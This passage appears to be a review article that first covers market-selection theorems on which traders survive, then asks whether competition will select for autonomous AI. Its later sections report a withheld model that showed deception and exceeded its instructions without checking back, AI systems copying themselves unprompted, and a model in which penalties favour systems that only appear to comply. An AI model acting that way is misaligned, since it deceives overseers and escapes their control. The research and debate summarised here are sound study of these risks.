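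Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, considers a trader whose error changes over time in a fixed pattern, and a rival who has correct beliefs and is equally patient and risk-averse. The mistaken trader vanishes if and only if the sum of their squared errors grows without limit. Being too optimistic one year and too pessimistic the next does not help, because squared errors cannot cancel out. The trader survives if the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but vanishes if it shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. Slow learners lose because a Bayesian's estimates improve at about the 1/√t rate.

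Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, disproved Theorem 8 of the 2006 paper with a counterexample. The theorem gave a sufficient condition for a trader to vanish when traders learn and may differ in patience. The proof for fixed beliefs and the comparison of traders A and B do not depend on it, but the counterexample means that the survival index cannot simply be applied to markets where traders both learn and differ in patience.

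### Incomplete markets

The proof needs complete markets because it starts from an efficient allocation. When some bets are unavailable, a trader who knows that others are wrong may be unable to profit from that knowledge, and differences in saving can then determine who survives.

Blume and Easley's handbook chapter of 2008 contains an example in which two equally patient traders start with the same wealth and can save only by buying one asset from a third trader. The asset always doubles their money. Trader 1 knows this, while trader 2 is certain that it triples their money and never learns. Their discount factor is about 0.35 and their relative risk aversion is 0.5. With these values, a trader who expects a higher return saves more, so trader 1 saves a quarter of their wealth in each period and trader 2 saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, so trader 2's wealth grows 1.5 times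 as fast. Trader 1's share of their combined wealth in period t is

1 / (1 + 1.5ᵗ⁻¹)

This share is 50% in period 1, about 16% in period 5 and 2.5% in period 10. If the traders could also bet on whether the asset would double or triple their money, trader 1 would take trader 2's wealth. A market with such bets has no equilibrium when each trader is completely certain, but Blume and Easley give a more complicated version without this problem.

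They admit that the example is contrived. A discount factor of 0.35 corresponds to about 20 years at an annual discount factor of 0.95, so ten periods last roughly two centuries. The example also assumes relative risk aversion below 1. Above 1, where economists usually put it, people who expect a higher return save less, because they can afford to consume more now. A pessimist would then save too much and take over instead. In either case, the survivor is wrong about the return and worse off than they could have been.

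In incomplete markets, accuracy is a poor guide to which traders survive, although mistaken traders do not always have the advantage. Blume and Easley describe a model by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky asset. This market usually drives someone out, but beliefs do not determine who, and in one case it is a patient trader with correct beliefs.

### Growing economies

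The proof also needs bounded resources, because otherwise the survivor's marginal utility could tend to zero. If total resources grow at a steady rate g, and each trader has a constant relative risk aversion γ, Blume and Easley show that the survival index becomes

s + (1 − γ)g

So traders with a lower γ have an advantage when the economy grows. In the coin example, suppose the two traders are equally patient. Trader 1, who is right, has a γ of 3, and trader 2, who believes the probability is 0.7, has a γ of 1. Trader 2 takes over if growth exceeds about 1.1% per period. If both have the same γ, the extra term is the same for both, and the more accurate trader wins again.

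γ measures risk aversion, but a trader with a high γ also dislikes consuming much more in some periods than in others. If the economy is growing, such a trader gives up part of their large future income to consume more now, and their share shrinks. This effect would be the same in an economy without risk.

Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, finds the same advantage for less risk-averse traders in a richer model where traders estimate a changing growth rate from a public signal. A trader who wrongly treats the signal as pure noise can outlast one who is very overconfident in it. The first trader still forecasts more accurately than the second, so the market is selecting for accurate forecasts rather than for a correct understanding of the signal.

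Traders who vanish can also keep affecting some prices if resources can fall close to zero, as Kogan and colleagues found. A bond that pays a fixed amount in the distant future is most valuable if the economy has done badly by then, and pessimists think this is more likely than others do. In Majumdar's model, how much a mistaken forecast affects the price of such a bond depends on the sum of the trader's errors up to the payment date. Optimistic and pessimistic errors cancel out in this sum, unlike in the sum of squared errors. If the sum never settles, the prices of bonds with different payment dates can reflect different traders' forecasts, however distant the dates, even though one of the traders is vanishing.

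### Other kinds of preferences

The theorems assume that traders maximize expected utility summed over time. Some people instead avoid bets whose odds they do not know. Blume and Easley discuss work by Scott Condie on traders who consider a set of probabilities and judge each plan by the least favorable one. If total resources are constant, these traders can survive by refusing to bet, but then they have no effect on prices. If total resources are uncertain and the true probabilities lie well inside their set, they vanish in competition with traders who have correct beliefs.

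Recursive preferences pose a more serious challenge. They separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time, whereas the standard utility function uses the single number γ for both. Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, a draft of a paper published in 2020, shows that when the two are separated, traders with wrong beliefs can survive alongside those with correct beliefs, or even drive them out. This can happen even when markets are complete and traders have identical preferences, including equal patience.

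QuantEcon breaks the result down into three effects on an optimist whose share of wealth has become very small. As in the noise-trader models, the optimist gains from holding more of the risky asset but loses log growth to larger swings in wealth. Optimists also expect high returns, which leads them to save more if they are willing enough to postpone consumption. Under standard preferences, these effects always add up to the difference in relative entropy, so the optimist loses, but they need not add up to that difference under recursive preferences.

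In one of the lecture's examples, growth has a standard deviation of 2% and the optimist overestimates growth by half a percentage point. Both traders are fairly willing to postpone consumption. The outcome depends on their relative risk aversion.

| Relative risk aversion | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| below 0.39 | either trader may take over, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | the trader with correct beliefs takes over |
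| 1.47 to 10.7 | both survive |
| above 10.7 | the optimist takes over |

Both traders survive over most of the usual range of relative risk aversion, 1 to 10, so this failure does not depend on extreme risk aversion. It does require the optimist to take very large positions. With a relative risk aversion of 5, and when the other trader holds almost all the wealth, the optimist would borrow enough to hold risky assets worth 3.5 times their own wealth. If lenders limited such borrowing, the result would change, but the market would no longer be complete.

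## Will competition select for autonomous AI?

Several authors have argued that competition will increase AI autonomy, the degree to which an AI system decides and acts without human approval. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a future in which people check the work of AI systems carefully at first, then stop after months or years without an error. Companies then give these systems vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. In this scenario, companies that resist "will simply be outcompeted", while the others expand.

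Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any sudden jump in what AI can do. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, so that companies with strict human oversight fall behind, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Investors would speed this up by moving capital to firms that can grow without hiring people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques such scenarios, Kulveit and colleagues' in particular, and points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI.

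The claim that competition will select for autonomous AI can mean three things. Firms that delegate more to AI may outgrow the rest. Competition may push every firm towards the most profitable level of AI autonomy, which could be low. Or selection may act on AI systems themselves, so that the more autonomous ones spread. The theorems about firms and traders are relevant to the first two claims, but only by analogy, because none of the models includes AI.

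### Applying the conditions to firms that use AI

Winter's results hold only if firms keep their practices long enough for selection to act on them. Firms' use of AI is probably changing too fast for that now. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, found that the text produced by ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that already had the product in June 2025, it grew almost fourfold. The autonomy a firm gives its AI today is therefore a poor guide to how much it will give in a few years.

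Competition also has to test practices under the conditions that will matter later. A firm that removes its human checks saves money every year and looks better run than rivals that keep them, until something goes wrong that the checks would have caught. In years when nothing like that happens, competition would favor removing the checks even if they were worth keeping.

If autonomy raises profits but owners pay those profits out, supervised rivals need not lose any customers. Patience matters for the same reason, because more patient owners reinvest more. In Blume and Easley's model of firms, a firm with a more patient owner can outlast a rival with a slightly higher return, but probably not one with an advantage as large as Hendrycks expects. Suppose autonomous firms earned 20% a year and supervised firms 5%. A supervised firm whose owner had a discount factor of 0.99 would outlast an autonomous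 firm only if the autonomous firm's owner had a discount factor below about 0.87. Patience could also favor autonomy, since the owners who expect the most from AI may be the most willing to reinvest everything they earn.

Firms with market power can afford to keep supervision that costs them money. But they may also give AI more autonomy than is profitable if this hurts their rivals even more, as Schaffer's argument about spite suggests.

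Outside investors can keep either kind of firm alive through years of losses. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where capital will go, autonomous firms could expand before they have earned anything, because investors believe in them. Investors who are wrong about these firms will reliably lose their influence only under conditions like those of the trader theorems, which include complete markets.

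Markets are incomplete if firms cannot insure against the failures of autonomous systems. A firm that must bear the resulting losses alone has a reason to keep humans in charge. If the losses fall on customers or the public and the firm never pays for them, competition favors more autonomy than it would if the firm bore the full cost.

### An example with rare failures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supervised firm grows by 5% every year. A fully autonomous firm grows by 20% in most years, but in one year out of ten, on average, a serious error goes unnoticed and the firm loses 80% of its capital. A third firm runs 40% of its business autonomously and supervises the rest, restoring this split every year.

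| Share of business run autonomously | Expected growth per year | Log growth rate | Capital after ten years with one failure, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.049 | 1.63 |
| 40% | 7% | 0.060 | 1.82 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.003 | 1.03 |

Full autonomy has the highest expected growth, but a fully autonomous firm typically falls behind both of the others. The log growth rate is highest when the firm delegates about 41% of its business. So competition among single firms does not select for the level of autonomy with the highest expected profit here. Dutta and Radner's maximizing firms fail for a related reason. They keep too little in reserve to survive a run of losses.

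The outcome is different for a large group of autonomous firms that fail independently. Each year about a tenth of them fail, and the group's total capital grows by almost exactly 10%. After ten years, its capital has risen by a factor of about 1.6 relative to that of an equally large group of supervised firms. Blume and Easley's reply to De Long and colleagues still applies, since any fixed number of autonomous firms must eventually fall behind. But a rough calculation suggests that a thousand of them would stay ahead for centuries, so the reply matters little in practice here.

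However, if the autonomous firms all depend on the same AI model, a flaw in it can hit them all in the same year. The group then does no better than a single firm. After ten years, it is ahead of the supervised group only if no failure has happened yet, which has a 35% chance. After 100 years, its chance of being ahead is about 21%.

Insurance would reverse this result if the firms' failures were independent. If autonomous firms could pool their losses at a fair price, each would grow by 10% every year and outgrow the supervised firms. Such insurance would be harder to offer if all the firms failed together.

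The example is also sensitive to the failure rate, which nobody would know in advance. If failures came in one year out of 15 instead of one in ten, full autonomy would have a log growth rate of 0.063 and would beat supervision even for a single firm. Ten years of records would hardly be enough to tell the two rates apart.

### Do firms that adopt AI grow faster?

Some firms that adopt AI grow faster, although the evidence is mostly about AI in general, not autonomous AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations, includes a study by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson of US firms between 2010 and 2018. Firms that invested in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products, and most of the extra growth was in larger firms. A French study covering 2018 to 2020 also associates AI adoption with higher sales and employment. Another French study finds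 that predictive AI makes a firm's productivity growth more volatile, mainly in firms that buy AI rather than develop it. If this volatility carries over to profits, it would lower those firms' log growth rates, as in the example above.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score the AI adoption that large US companies described in their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. By 2025, 11% of the companies had built AI deeply into their business. Profit margins followed a J-curve and were lower in the early stages of adoption and higher in the later stages. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between adoption and either revenue per employee or capital spending, and they do not claim that AI caused the difference in margins.

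The J-curve matters for selection because adopters without reserves or patient investors could fail during the dip, even if adoption would eventually have made them more profitable. Deep adoption has also not been linked to capital spending, so there is no sign yet that deep adopters use their higher margins to expand. However, firms can expand in ways that capital spending does not capture, such as by buying AI services.

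A simple comparison of growth rates would be misleading. Chatterji and colleagues found that public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were already larger and more valuable than those without it, and spent more on research, so they might have grown faster anyway. Employment is a particularly poor measure of growth because a firm that replaces staff with AI can increase its sales while employing fewer people. Chatterji and colleagues cite work by Kim and Koning showing that startups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms.

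None of these studies measures how much the AI does without approval. ChatGPT Enterprise customers, for example, mostly used it for chat and similar tasks rather than to run agents that work on their own. The studies are therefore weak evidence that firms with more autonomous AI outgrow firms that supervise theirs.

### Adoption without selection

Firms may also adopt autonomy because they expect it to be profitable or because they see others doing it. Hendrycks's own scenario includes companies that copy more capable AI designs from their competitors. This is adaptation, which can be much faster than selection. If autonomous firms started with 10% of an industry's capital and grew by 10% a year while supervised firms grew by 5%, the autonomous firms would take about 47 years to reach half of the total. By contrast, the sevenfold rise in ChatGPT Enterprise's output took nine months, and about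 half of the increase came from firms that already had the product.

If autonomy spreads within a few years, it will therefore probably be because firms choose it and copy each other, and the limits of selection would do little to stop that. Imitation can also spread autonomy beyond the level that is best for a firm's long-run growth, as it can with noise trading. In the example above, if failures are independent, about 90% of autonomous firms outgrow every supervised firm in a given year, so a manager who copied last year's fastest-growing firm would nearly always copy an autonomous one.

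Firms can also choose less autonomy. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it said surpassed its rival Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October and was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

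OpenAI did this under strong competitive pressure. When it paused some other work over safety concerns in August, Anthropic insisted that it had no need to slow down, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So competition does not always force a leading firm to release a more autonomous model as soon as it can.

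The case is weak evidence against the selection claim. OpenAI may have judged that it would lose customers by releasing a deceptive model, in which case holding it back was also the profitable choice. The claim is also about what happens to firms that keep making such choices, which a single decision cannot show.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks argues that natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between successive generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market that meets these conditions. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

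Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was an altered copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral condition, they removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. They ran each condition ten times.

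| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Charging for tokens caused accuracy to collapse, although the market did not reward wrong answers. Agents that write out their working are more accurate but use more tokens, so selecting for short answers also reduced accuracy. By the end, prompts in this market contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and never learned how the market worked. The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but they went in the opposite direction, so altering prompts alone does not explain the collapse.

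The experiment did not test autonomy, but one can infer that if agents that ask for approval less often are also cheaper or faster, a market that rewards low cost could select for autonomy without anyone intending it. The design makes selection unusually easy because prompts never change during an agent's life, failure comes quickly, and every newcomer copies a successful agent. The agents do not trade with one another, and customers in the token market pay for answers without checking them. The market with fines shows that selection can benefit customers when they do check.

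Researchers disagree about whether AI systems outside the laboratory undergo this kind of selection. In a 2026 paper warning about "evolvable AI", Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished breeder scenarios, in which humans decide which systems to copy, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how close ecosystem scenarios are. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* compares AI developers' current methods to the domestication of animals, because humans set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and Boudry argues in *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs* that even a highly competitive AI race is unlikely to make AI systems selfish or power-hungry.

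The two sides agree about the danger of uncontrolled evolution. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) accepts Hendrycks's warning for superintelligent AI systems that reproduce and compete without human supervision. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behavior and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. It adds that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, though it accepts that this ability did not evolve. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable criteria for when a system has become able to evolve, which would make the disagreement easier to settle.

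Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that users' demands select AI systems for usefulness rather than for survival. This should make them submissive and inclined to flatter, with no drive to dominate. But the argument is about what AI systems want, and it doesn't rule out selection for autonomy. If users find it convenient to let an agent act without asking, selection for usefulness favors autonomy. The same selection should work against agents that exceed their instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, but only if users or developers notice.

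Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model what would happen if AI systems competed to reproduce. The systems belong to lineages, each sharing a model and infrastructure, so one shock can hit a whole lineage. Each system either uses part of its resources to serve humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behavior, or puts everything into copying itself. After a shock, humans help to restore the systems, and they may favor the aligned ones. Selection favors the lineage with the highest log growth rate. Some aligned behavior can raise that rate by helping a lineage recover from shocks, even though it slows growth in normal times.

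Let p be the probability of a shock in each generation and c the share of resources that aligned behavior costs. Let h be a lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by humans' capacity to restore it. If humans direct their help perfectly and offer no other rewards, the share of aligned behavior that selection favors is

p/c − (1 − p)h

or zero if this is negative, and one if it exceeds one. With p at 2% and c at 10%, the share is 20% for a lineage that depends entirely on humans. It falls to about 10% when h is 0.1, and to zero when h reaches about 0.2. Accuracy matters as well. Even if the lineage cannot restore itself at all, selection favors no aligned behavior unless humans direct their help correctly more than about 86% of the time.

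Autonomy here means the ability to recover without human help, not the freedom to act without approval. Lo and Zhao show that selection can increase it. Once self-repair protects better than the same resources spent on helping humans, the favored lineage switches completely to self-repair. Humans may also stop directing their help carefully, because those who do so bear the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Harsh penalties for misbehavior can favor systems that merely appear to comply.

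The model has no firms or prices, and it assumes the competition between lineages that Boudry thinks is still far off. Its result depends on help being scarce outside emergencies. If people reward aligned systems in normal times by enough to offset the disadvantage of providing the service, selection favors fully aligned behavior, however well the systems can repair themselves.
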